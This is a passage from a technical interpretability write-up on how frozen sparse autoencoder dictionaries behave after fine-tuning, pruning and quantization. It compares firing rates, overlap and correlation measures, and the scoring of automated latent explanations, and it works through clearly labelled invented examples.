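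The same algebra applies to frozen transfer. If fine-tuning shifts the average activation by Δμ, each latent's pre-activation changes by w·Δμ on every token, which has the same effect as changing its bias. Latents can then die, revive or become dense even if the activations vary from text to text as before. This could explain Gemma's thousands of weakly firing latents, but Kutsyk and colleagues didn't test it. A simple test would be to subtract Δμ from the target model's activations and count the weakly firing latents again.

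*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* leaves this effect out of its list of disrupted latents, because it subtracts the average change before looking for the main directions of change. It also adds the number of tokens on which a latent switches on to the number on which it switches off, so a latent can rank high on the list without any change in its firing rate.

The length of the activation vectors matters too. Suppose all activations become 10% longer with no change in direction. If a latent's values are normally distributed around zero and its threshold stays where it was, its rate rises as follows:

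| Rate in source | Rate in target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 times |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 5.3 times |

Rare latents are the most sensitive to changes in scale because their thresholds are far out in the tail of the distribution. A fivefold rise in a rare latent's firing rate may be a side effect of a small change in scale, so researchers should compare it with the shift in other latents that had similar rates.

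A few unusual tokens can also determine a latent's rate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 62 latents in a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary that fire almost only on the first token of a sequence. Such a latent fires on about 0.1% of tokens in sequences of 1,024 tokens and 0.4% in sequences of 256, even in the same model. Leaving out first tokens reduced the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so this isn't a general solution.

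A change in the mix of text has a similar effect. If a latent fires on 2% of tokens in mathematical text and never elsewhere, its overall firing rate is 0.02% when mathematics makes up 1% of the sample and 0.2% when it makes up 10%. Running both models on the same text prevents this shift, but the choice of text still matters. Kutsyk and colleagues note that they tested their fine-tuned models only on the dictionaries' original training data, although people mostly use such models for mathematics and code. A latent could behave normally on web pages but fail on the kind of text the model was fine-tuned for.

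### What TopK dictionaries hide

The firing rates of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number of active latents per token. In a TopK dictionary this sum is normally K, whichever model supplies the activations, so a rise like Gemma's from 54 to 85 active latents could not appear. Lengthening all activations by 10% would also barely change the rates, because the ranking of latents would shift only through their biases.

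The fixed total also means that if one latent fires more often, others must fire less, even if their own values haven't changed. Simon and colleagues distinguish latents whose values are never positive from those that have positive values but never rank among the top K. A latent of the second kind may still respond to the right text in the target model but rank below others. Researchers can find these cases by saving the values before selecting the top K.

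### Lost features and moved directions

When a latent dies in the target model, a frozen dictionary cannot show whether the model has lost the feature or represents it in a different direction. Suppose a latent has encoder direction (1, 0) and bias −1.5, and text about chess produces the activation (2, 0) in the source model. The latent's value is 0.5, so it fires. If fine-tuning removes the feature, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the value is −1.5. If fine-tuning instead turns the feature's direction by 45 degrees, the activation becomes (1.41, 1.41) and the value is −0.09. ReLU gives zero in both cases, although in the second the model represents chess as strongly as before. The values before ReLU differ here, but a 90-degree turn would also give −1.5.

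Kutsyk and colleagues accept this limit in the discussion below their post, where a reader suggested using dead latents to find features a fine-tuned model can no longer recognise. They propose training a second dictionary on the fine-tuned model and looking for a latent that fires in the same pattern. If there isn't one, the feature may be gone, but that conclusion depends on the second dictionary having found everything the model represents, which they call a strong assumption. Dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts also differ.

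Another reader suggested fitting a single-layer model to predict a latent's activations from the residual stream, which would take less compute. Fitting it to predict the latent's activations in the source model from the target model's residual stream would show whether some other direction now carries the feature. The test needs held-out text, because a direction in thousands of dimensions can fit a few dozen firings by chance.

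The cause is just as ambiguous when a dead latent starts to fire. It may be responding to a new feature, or to an old one whose representation has shifted enough to activate it.

### Pruned models

Magnitude pruning removes a model's smallest weights by setting them to zero. A method called Wanda also takes into account how large a weight's inputs usually are, so it keeps small weights that are heavily used. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* reports these results for frozen dictionaries:

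| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 11.4 | 1.1% |
| | 20%, magnitude | 94 | 10.2 | 1.5% |
| | 30%, magnitude | 333 | 10.0 | 2.4% |
| | 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 7.7% |
| | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 10.4 | 1.6% |
| | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 11.0 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 89.4 | 26.7% |
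| | 30%, magnitude | 2,359 | 52.9 | 36.9% |
| | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 57.9 | 53.3% |
| | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 93.1 | 28.3% |
| | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 111.9 | 37.3% |

The largest relative change is in Gemma 3 1B, where the average number of active latents per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper suggests that many latents became inactive, but the average can't show how many. The same fall could occur if seven latents that had fired on every token died, or if every latent fired about 60% less often. By then the model was also useless, with a perplexity above a million, which is worse than guessing at random from Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

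A stable average number of active latents is not reassuring either. With half its weights removed by Wanda, Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, so it could barely predict text, but its average number of active latents fell only from 11.4 to 11.0. The paper concludes that existing dictionaries remain usable on Wanda-pruned models with up to half the weights removed. For Gemma 3, this conclusion rests on low unexplained variance, even though the pruned model barely works. Unexplained variance also makes reconstruction look better than it is for this model family. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share in Gemma Scope 2 is about 2.1 times as large when the dominant direction is left out.

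In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and applied the original dictionary at layer 12. In the residual stream, 99.9% of its latents fired at least once, and 82 were active per token. The 0.2% of latents that were dense produced 8.8% of all firings. With so few dead or dense latents, the dictionary seems healthy, but the study doesn't give the same figures for the unpruned model, so it doesn't show how far any firing rate shifted.

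The study's main claim is that the original dictionary does about as well as one trained on the pruned model. This is weak evidence that the old latents still work, because the newly trained dictionary was hardly sparse. It had 4,659 active latents per token, and 81% of its latents were dense.

Two studies suggest that pruning disrupts frequent latents more than rare ones. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* trained new TopK dictionaries on the original and pruned models and looked for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, the match rate fell with every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent.

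The study uses random seed 0 as its reference. If both dictionaries started from the same random weights, rare latents might match only because training had barely moved them. Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds would test this, though few latents match across seeds even when the model is the same.

Duan's result doesn't have this problem, because the dictionary was frozen. After magnitude pruning removed only 16% of Gemma 2 2B's weights, 39% of the tested latents kept an activation similarity above 0.9, and losses were greater among latents that fired more often. This supports the pattern for latents above the 0.1% cutoff but doesn't show what happens to rarer ones.

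### Is a newly dense latent broken?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that dense latents come from the model's activations, although researchers have often suspected that they are by-products of SAE training. Working at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed from the activations all the directions used by an SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as usual. So a latent that goes from firing on 0.1% of tokens to 20% looks broken, but its density may reflect the model's activations.

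Prior work found that most latents firing on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One fires when the activation lies on one side along a line, and the other fires when it lies on the opposite side. After transfer, a small constant shift along that line could make one fire more and the other less, so their rates should be interpreted together.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds, using these tests:

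| Kind | What the latent tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go towards the expected topic |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate the model's certainty | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output least |
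| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

These kinds account for less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers think some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents that track sentence and paragraph position occur mainly before layer 10, and the total number of dense latents rises in the last two layers, where alphabet latents become dense. A count of dense latents in the target model therefore needs a baseline from the same layer of the source model.

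The results apply to latents that were already dense in the model the SAE was trained on, where training had fitted their directions to the activations. A latent that becomes dense only after frozen transfer has not been fitted to the target model's activations, so it may fire widely only because the average activation has moved past its threshold. That is the likely explanation if correcting for Δμ returns the latent to its old rate. If it remains dense and passes one of the six tests, it probably tracks something real in the target model. A stronger test would be to train a new SAE on the target model and check whether it learns a dense latent with the same direction.

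Even a meaningful dense latent may not have one fixed label. Sun and colleagues amplified one latent from each of 11 pairs of context-binding latents and asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages the output resembled. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts.

If a latent labelled "contracts" now fires on a fifth of all tokens, the label does not describe everything it fires on, whether or not the latent is broken. The label may still fit the strongest activations. If it does, and only weak activations have spread to other text, a higher threshold could make the label usable again.

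## Does each latent still fire on the same text?

Latents mostly still fire on the same text in Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on mathematics, but mostly do not in Gemma v1 2B after fine-tuning on Python. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the base and fine-tuned models was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Other ways of comparing the texts that trigger a latent can give very different results for the same latent.

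### Three measures, one latent

All three measures start like the firing-rate check, with the same text going through both models and the same frozen dictionary encoding the activations.

Top-example overlap compares the k passages on which the latent fires most strongly in each model. If L_S is the list from the source model and L_T the list from the target model, their Jaccard overlap is the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

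$$J_{top} = \frac{|L_S \cap L_T|}{|L_S \cup L_T|}$$

Firing-set overlap applies the same formula to all the tokens on which the latent fires, however weakly. These sets are F_S and F_T:

$$J_{fire} = \frac{|F_S \cap F_T|}{|F_S \cup F_T|}$$

Activation similarity also takes account of how strongly the latent fires. With x and y as the latent's activations on the same token in the source and target models, and E as an average over tokens, it is the Pearson correlation over all tokens, including those on which both are zero:

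$$r = \frac{E[xy]-E[x]\,E[y]}{\sqrt{\left(E[x^2]-E[x]^2\right)\left(E[y^2]-E[y]^2\right)}}$$

Take an invented latent that fires on 400 of 256,000 tokens in the source model and 440 in the target, with 390 in common:

| Number of tokens | Activation in source | Activation in target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 362 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 255,550 | 0 | 0 |

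Suppose the 28 strongest firings are all in different passages. Each model's top-20 list then contains the 20 passages with an activation of 10 in that model, and the two lists share 12. The top-example overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. The firing-set overlap is 390/450, or 0.87, and the activation similarity is 0.99.

The overlap of 0.43 is far above chance. Two random sets of 20 tokens out of 256,000 would share 0.0016 tokens on average. If the text consists of 2,000 passages of 128 tokens each, two random lists of 20 passages would share 0.2 passages on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005.

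The firing sets of dense latents overlap more by chance. If a latent fires on a fraction p of tokens in each model, and the two sets are unrelated, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). That is under 0.001 for the invented latent but 0.33 for one that fires on half of all tokens. The overlap also can't exceed the smaller firing rate divided by the larger. A latent that fires three times as often in the target model has an overlap of at most 0.33, even if it still fires on every token it fired on in the original model.

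### How the measures come apart

Two more invented latents show the opposite pattern: their strongest firings stay on the same tokens, but their weaker firings change a lot. The first fires at strength 50 on the same 20 tokens in both models. It also fires at strength 2 on 380 other tokens in each model, but none of those tokens are shared. The second fires at about strength 10 on 40 tokens and at strength 1 on 360. A shift in the model's average activation lowers all these values by 1, so the weak firings disappear.

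| What changed | Top-20 overlap | Firing-set overlap | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties at the top changed order | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Weak firings moved to other text | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Weak firings disappeared | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

When tokens have nearly equal activations, small changes can alter which ones make a top-k list. Suppose a latent fires on 400 tokens, and its activations on them are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between the two models. The models' top-20 lists would then share about 13 tokens on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.47. Real activations have longer tails, which would make the top of the list more stable, but an overlap near 0.5 is compatible with a latent that has hardly changed.

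A top-k list also leaves out weak firings, which are usually the large majority. In the latent whose weak firings moved, 95% of firings are on different text, but the top-20 overlap is still perfect. The correlation also stays high, because squaring the strengths gives 20 firings at strength 50 a total weight of 50,000, compared with 1,520 for 380 firings at strength 2.

Firing-set overlap has the opposite problem because it counts every firing equally, including those barely above zero. It therefore gives similar scores to the latent whose weak firings moved and the one whose weak firings disappeared, though the consequences for a label are different. Two simpler fractions distinguish them: the share of source firings that remain in the target, and the share of target firings that were already present in the source. Both are 5% for the first latent, while the second has 10% and 100%. A monitor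 using this second latent would miss some text but raise no new false alarms.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* ranks disrupted latents by a measure related to firing-set overlap, the number of tokens in exactly one of the two firing sets. Because this count isn't divided by the size of the union, it tends to rank frequent latents higher. A latent with 10,000 firings that changes on 500 tokens ranks above a latent with 100 firings that changes on all of them.

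All three measures stay the same if a latent fires twice as strongly everywhere, which is appropriate for checking whether it still fires on the same text.

### Sampling the whole activation range

Researchers can fix this by comparing firings at every strength. They can divide the range between zero and the latent's highest activation into, say, ten bands, and find what share of the source model's firings in each band remain in the target model. They then repeat the comparison starting from the target's firings. For the latent whose weak firings moved, 100% of the firings in the top band would remain and 0% of those in the bottom band.

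Researchers can get these counts without reading the text. To judge whether new firings fit the old label, they need to read some of it, and can draw a few passages from each band. When the bands have equal width, this sample greatly over-represents strong firings, so any estimate for the latent as a whole has to weight each band by its number of firings.

Most of the work is reading passages. Five passages from each of ten bands in two models make 100 passages per latent, compared with 40 for two top-20 lists. A dictionary of 65,536 latents would require reading about 6.6 million passages, so in practice researchers would check a random sample of latents. A rare latent that fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens will do so only about 26 times in 256,000 tokens, which is too few to fill the bands.

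Storage is a smaller problem. Activation similarity needs only five running sums per latent and firing-set overlap only three counts, but sampling by strength requires saving individual activations. A full table for 256,000 tokens and 65,536 latents has nearly 17 billion entries per model. If 90 latents fire on each token, only about 23 million entries are nonzero, and saving just those takes a few hundred megabytes. Kutsyk and colleagues halved their sample to 128,000 tokens when they plotted the distribution of activation strengths, because they kept all the activations in memory.

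### Activation similarity after fine-tuning

Kutsyk and colleagues took activation similarity from a 2023 analysis by Anthropic, which tested whether different models learn the same features. The Anthropic researchers trained two one-layer transformers on the same data from different random seeds, and trained a separate dictionary on each. For every latent in one dictionary, they searched the other for the latent with the most strongly correlated activations over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they ran the same search on the models' individual neurons.

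*Semantic Convergence* (2025) also used activation correlation to match latents between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and found the strongest overlap in the middle layers. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) counts a feature in one SAE as present in a second if its activations have a correlation above 0.9 with those of at least one latent in the second.

A frozen dictionary requires no search, because each latent is compared with the latent of the same number, such as latent 4,071 in the source with latent 4,071 in the target. The results are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.72 above, which comes from choosing the best match among thousands of candidates for each latent.

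For each pair of models, Kutsyk and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 latents that fired on between 0.001% and 10% of tokens. For Mistral, most of the correlations were between 0.9 and 1. For Gemma, they varied widely, and about 10% were above 0.8. The researchers concluded that any of these latents that were interpretable in the base model would most likely remain so. They also wondered whether the 10% was just noise, but didn't read the texts to check.

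Chance is an unlikely explanation. Unrelated latents that fire on a small fraction of 256,000 tokens have correlations near zero, and the sampling error on a share of 10% among 1,000 latents is about one percentage point. A more serious possibility is that a few unusual tokens produced the high correlations. About 0.24% of Gemma's activation vectors are extremely long, or roughly 600 in this sample. Kutsyk and colleagues left them in when they measured activation similarity. They also found that the two models' activations were nearly identical on the first token of a text but differed considerably on later tokens.

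Suppose a latent fires at strength 50 on those 600 tokens in both models. It also fires at strength 3 on 1,000 ordinary tokens in the base model and on 1,000 other ordinary tokens in the fine-tuned model. Its activation similarity would be 0.99, even though it fires on different ordinary text in each model. Recalculating the correlations without the long vectors would show whether this happened in Gemma, which is unknown. The same test would be worthwhile for Mistral, where 0.7% of the vectors are extremely long.

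The correlation is also less reliable for very rare latents. A latent at the lower limit of 0.001% fires on only two or three tokens in the sample, so one strong firing that both models share can give it a correlation close to 1.

### Why high logit similarity shows little

Kutsyk and colleagues also measured logit similarity, which compares a latent's direct effect on the output. A model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction d by the same matrix gives its logit weights, which approximate how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score. Logit similarity is the correlation between the weights in the two models:

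$$\ell_S = U_S\,d, \qquad \ell_T = U_T\,d$$

The average was 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. At first, the researchers thought the Gemma result suggested that the latents with high activation similarity had also kept their effects on the output.

They then added a correction to their post. The decoder direction d belongs to the frozen dictionary and is identical in both formulas, so only the unembedding matrix can differ. If fine-tuning leaves that matrix unchanged, every latent has a logit similarity of exactly 1, even if it never fires in the target model. The high averages therefore show only that fine-tuning changed the unembedding matrix very little. The researchers say they never checked whether the fine-tuned model still represents the feature along d.

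As support, the correction gives the ratio of the two Gemma matrices' Frobenius norms, 1.117. But a Frobenius norm measures only a matrix's overall size, so completely different matrices can have the same norm. The logit similarities are better evidence that the matrices are alike, but logit weights leave out what later layers do with a latent's direction, and these dictionaries read the residual stream well before the end of either model.

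Logit similarity is more informative when each model has its own dictionary. In Anthropic's one-layer models, the best-matched pair of latents for Arabic script had an activation similarity of 0.91 but a logit similarity of only 0.23, mostly because of small, apparently random effects on irrelevant tokens. Another pair, which fires on the abbreviation of a journal's name, had an activation similarity of 0.98 and a negative logit similarity. (The analysis also tried attribution correlation, which multiplies each activation by the latent's logit weight for the token that actually comes next.)

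The cosine similarity between decoder directions is also uninformative after frozen transfer, because it is always 1. Between separately trained dictionaries, it can be a good substitute for activation similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two dictionaries for GPT-2 and reports a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between the two measures where decoder cosines were above 0.5. However, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from three random seeds and describes a matched latent whose top-activating contexts show the same pattern for all three seeds, even though its decoder cosines are only 0.65 and 0.79. So in a refitted dictionary, whose decoder directions can move, a latent with a modest decoder cosine may still fire on the same text.

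### Activation similarity in quantized models

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Duan rounded the weights of two models to between 8 and 4 bits, applied the original dictionaries, and calculated each latent's activation similarity with the 16-bit model. The paper counts a latent as surviving above 0.9, degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged below 0.5. For the latents of Gemma 2 2B above the study's 0.1% firing-rate cutoff, the results were:

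| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Average activation similarity | Above 0.9 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 0.966 | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 0.943 | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 0.891 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 0.764 | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 0.494 | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better, but nearly a fifth of the latents fell below 0.9. In Pythia-70M, which is about 30 times smaller, the share of latents above 0.9 similarly fell from 98% at 8 bits to 62% at 6 bits and 15% at 4 bits.

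The averages alone would be misleading. At 6 bits the average is 0.891, close to the cut-off, but about half of the latents fall below it. The share that passes also depends on the cut-off chosen. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of latents pass at 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. None of Gemma's latents fell below 0.5 at 6 bits, so in Duan's terms quantization had blurred but not destroyed them.

The best single predictor of survival was a latent's highest activation in the original model. Among the quarter of Gemma's latents with the lowest peaks, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Duan's explanation is that rounding adds a disturbance to every latent, and strong signals stand out above it. In the simplest version of this idea, the target activation is the source activation plus independent noise, and the activation similarity is

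$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}}$$

A latent passes the 0.9 cut-off if the noise variance is less than about 23% of the variance of the latent's activations. The same noise can therefore make a weak latent miss the cut-off while barely affecting a strong one.

However, a sparse latent's variance depends heavily on its few strongest firings. A latent with a high peak could pass because those firings are stable, even if its weak firings have moved to other text, as in the invented example. Duan's regression can't separate the two explanations. Its predictors include the peak, the average activation, and how far the peak exceeds the average. On a logarithmic scale, the third is exactly the first minus the second, so their separate coefficients have no clear meaning. Recalculating the correlation without each latent's strongest firings would be a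 direct test.

### Top-example overlap between different models

No published work appears to measure top-example overlap for a frozen dictionary moved from a source model to a target model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* has the nearest result, using a single SAE in a space shared by several models. For 590 of the SAE's latents, it compares the inputs that activate the latent most in different models. The median Jaccard overlap was 0.569, and the top tenth of latents were above 0.778. If the lists are equally long, a Jaccard overlap of J means that they share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their entries, so the median latent shared about 73% of its top inputs between models.

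This is a high figure for models from different families, but the method favours agreement. Training the shared space pulled together the different models' activations for the same text, and the SAE learned from all four source models. The researchers also screened models for compatibility first, and rejected five of nine candidates, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral-7B. The 590 latents are under 2% of the dictionary's 32,768. The paper doesn't report how far below 1 the overlap would be for two near-identical models. The two example latents, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, have overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82 because the researchers chose them from the high-overlap group.

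The same paper reports a different overlap that is easy to confuse with this one. At each of 4,096 text positions, it compares the sets of 32 latents active in two models, and finds an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, or 24 latents in common. In a table with a row for every token and a column for every latent, this measure compares rows, while top-example and firing-set overlap compare columns. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares rows within a single model, for example between a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic script and the same sentence in Latin script, and Galichin and colleagues compared rows between base and chat models. Frequent latents make up most of the active latents in each row, so high agreement between rows is weak evidence about any particular rare latent.

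### The choice of text

Top examples depend on the corpus as well as the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be misleading even when the model stays the same. They ran BERT, an early language model, on about 625,000 sentences from four corpora and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer.

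On Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. On novels, its top sentences included ones about characters taking a document out of a briefcase and a business card out of a pocket. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear, simple label.

Two annotators both found a theme in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct themes across the four corpora. Random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as neurons, with themes in 27 of 33 sets.

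Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A neuron's top sentences from one corpus all come from the same region, where neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the top sentences share a theme that may have little to do with the neuron. For 62% of the pairs of corpora they compared, every top-ten sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top-ten sentence from the other, so the top sentences from one corpus can be in the middle of the range in another.

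SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A neuron has top-activating sentences in any corpus, even an irrelevant one, while a sparse latent can fail to fire on a corpus that doesn't contain its concept. But a latent's top examples can still make it seem to detect something broader than it does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a Gemma 2 9B latent with the explanation "mentions of living rooms" that fires on the phrase in English but not in French. Testing on English text alone would not reveal that limit or show whether fine-tuning had removed it.

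When someone moves a dictionary from a base model to a chat model, running both models on both web text and conversations separates the effect of the model from the effect of the text. The published top examples usually come from web text. Comparing them only with new examples from conversations would give two lists with no passages in common, which could suggest different themes even if the models were identical. If the chat model writes the conversations, the base model has to read those same conversations, because two models writing their own answers would produce different tokens.

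Using only web text has the opposite risk of hiding a real change. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide a likely example in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and followed its latents through 13 checkpoints, using one SAE trained on activations from all of them. The latents that grew stronger fired mainly on arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Many of these tokens are common in worked solutions but much rarer in ordinary web pages, so the same comparison on web text might have found little. Their drift scores measured the change in each latent's average activation and so, like firing rates, could not detect a latent that had switched from firing on one kind of text to another.

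Mixing corpora helps only if researchers also report the results for each corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) answers the concern about illusions partly by noting that its top prompts for each neuron come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large, varied text collection. This makes it less likely that a neuron's apparent theme is peculiar to one corpus, but a combined score can still hide a failure on one of them. Suppose a latent fires on the same 400 web tokens in both models, but on 40 chat tokens in the source model and 40 different chat tokens in the target. Its firing-set overlap is 1 on web text, 0 on chat text and 0.83 on the two together.

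## Do automated explanations still fit after transfer?

To test whether an explanation still fits, researchers have to score the explanation written for the source model on passages that activate the latent in the target model. A high score for a new explanation written for the target model wouldn't show that the latent kept its meaning, because a latent whose meaning has changed completely can be just as easy to describe.

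### From passages to a score

A language model called the explainer writes an explanation of a latent based on the latent's example passages. To test the explanation, researchers give it to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to try to predict where the latent fires in new passages.

Studies differ in the number and kind of examples they give the explainer. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses 20 passages of 32 tokens each, 10 that make the latent fire and 10 random ones. Korznikov and colleagues use up to 15 passages, all from the latent's strongest firings. Using only the strongest firings probably lowers the scores, since Paulo and colleagues found that explanations score significantly better when the examples come from the whole range of activations. Some newer explainers work in several rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026)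 uses an agent that generates hypotheses about a latent, refines them and ranks them.

The three main scores differ in what the scorer has to predict:

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | Whether the latent fires on the words marked in a passage | Share of correct answers |
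| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the real activations |

A typical detection test has 50 passages on which the latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. Fuzzing can catch an explanation that names the right topic but doesn't identify the words on which the latent fires. If a latent fires only on the word "party" in contracts, the explanation "contracts" does well in detection, but it doesn't help the scorer decide whether "party" or "hereby" should be marked. In simulation, as in activation similarity, a few very strong firings can dominate the correlation.

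Scoring explanations costs much more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about 5 dollars explaining 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B, then about 45 dollars scoring the explanations with detection and fuzzing, using 100 examples per latent for each method. Someone with a limited budget may therefore be tempted to relabel a dictionary without scoring the new labels.

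### Why comparing the wording is not enough

One way to test agreement is to explain the latent in each model and compare the two explanations, either by reading them or by asking a language model whether they mean the same thing. But explanations of the same latent in the same model can also differ. In separate experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o explain some of the same latents in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. For latent 78823, Claude described places, attractions and experiences, particularly in travel and tourism, while GPT-4o described events, activities or items in particular locations. If these explanations had come from a source and a target model, a reader might have concluded that the latent's meaning had shifted away from tourism. For the latent that responds to living rooms, the two explanations agreed closely.

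An explanation's wording also depends on the text the explainer reads. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) explained latents using passages from school mathematics problems. They explained one latent as "Aquarium capacity or fish population size", which fits problems about fish tanks. But when they activated it in place of a latent for the name Mike, the model wrote about Aquaman. An explainer that had read ordinary web pages might have described the latent quite differently.

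Matching explanations can also be misleading. If the explainer gets only the examples where the latent fires most strongly, it can write the same explanation for both models even though the latent fires mostly on different text in the second model.

The better test keeps the explanation from the source model fixed and scores it against the latent's activations in the target model. The explanation's wording then matters only if it changes the scorer's predictions.

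### Four scores for each latent

With two explanations and two models, each latent has four possible scores. Suppose that a detection test takes its firing passages evenly from ten groups, ordered by activation strength. The scorer accepts 90% of the passages that match an explanation and 4% of those that don't. If h is the share of firing passages that it accepts and f the share of non-firing ones, the detection score is

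$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(h + 1 - f)$$

An explanation that fits all of a latent's firings then scores (0.90 + 0.96)/2, or 0.93. Here are four invented latents:

| What happened | Source explanation | Target explanation | Source explanation on source | Source explanation on target | Target explanation on source | Target explanation on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak firings moved | "contracts" | "contracts" | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
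| Only the wording changed | "indemnity clauses" | "promises to cover another party's losses" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Meaning replaced | "contracts" | "recipes" | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Change hidden by a broad label | "legal text" | "legal text" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the source model, the latent whose weak firings changed after transfer fires only on contracts. In the target, the strongest tenth of its firings are still on contracts, but the rest are on recipes. An explainer given only the passages with the strongest firings writes "contracts" for both models, so the explanations match even though the latent now fires mostly on different text. On the target's 50 firing passages, the scorer accepts on average 4.5 of the 5 contracts and 1.8 of the 45 recipes, so the score falls to 0.54.

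The indemnity latent is the reverse case. Its two explanations share no words, but it fires on the same text in both models and all four scores are high.

Scoring only new explanations can hide a change in a latent's meaning. For the latent whose meaning was replaced, "recipes" scores 0.93 in the target model, as high as "contracts" did in the source. A researcher who saw only those two scores would think the latent had transferred perfectly, but anyone still using the old label would be wrong about every firing.

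None of the four scores detects the change in the latent labelled "legal text", which fires on contracts in the source model and on court judgments in the target. The label fits both, and few of the random non-firing passages are legal text. A harder test would use contracts that activated the latent in the source but not in the target as its non-firing passages. The scorer would accept 90% of these too, so the score would fall to 0.50.

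Testing on equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages also makes broad explanations look better than they are. If the latent fires on one passage in 1,000 in ordinary text, only about 1 in 45 of the passages accepted by the same scorer would make the latent fire, yet the detection score would still be 0.93. A high score therefore shows that the explanation covers most of the firings, but not that the latent fires on most of the text the explanation covers.

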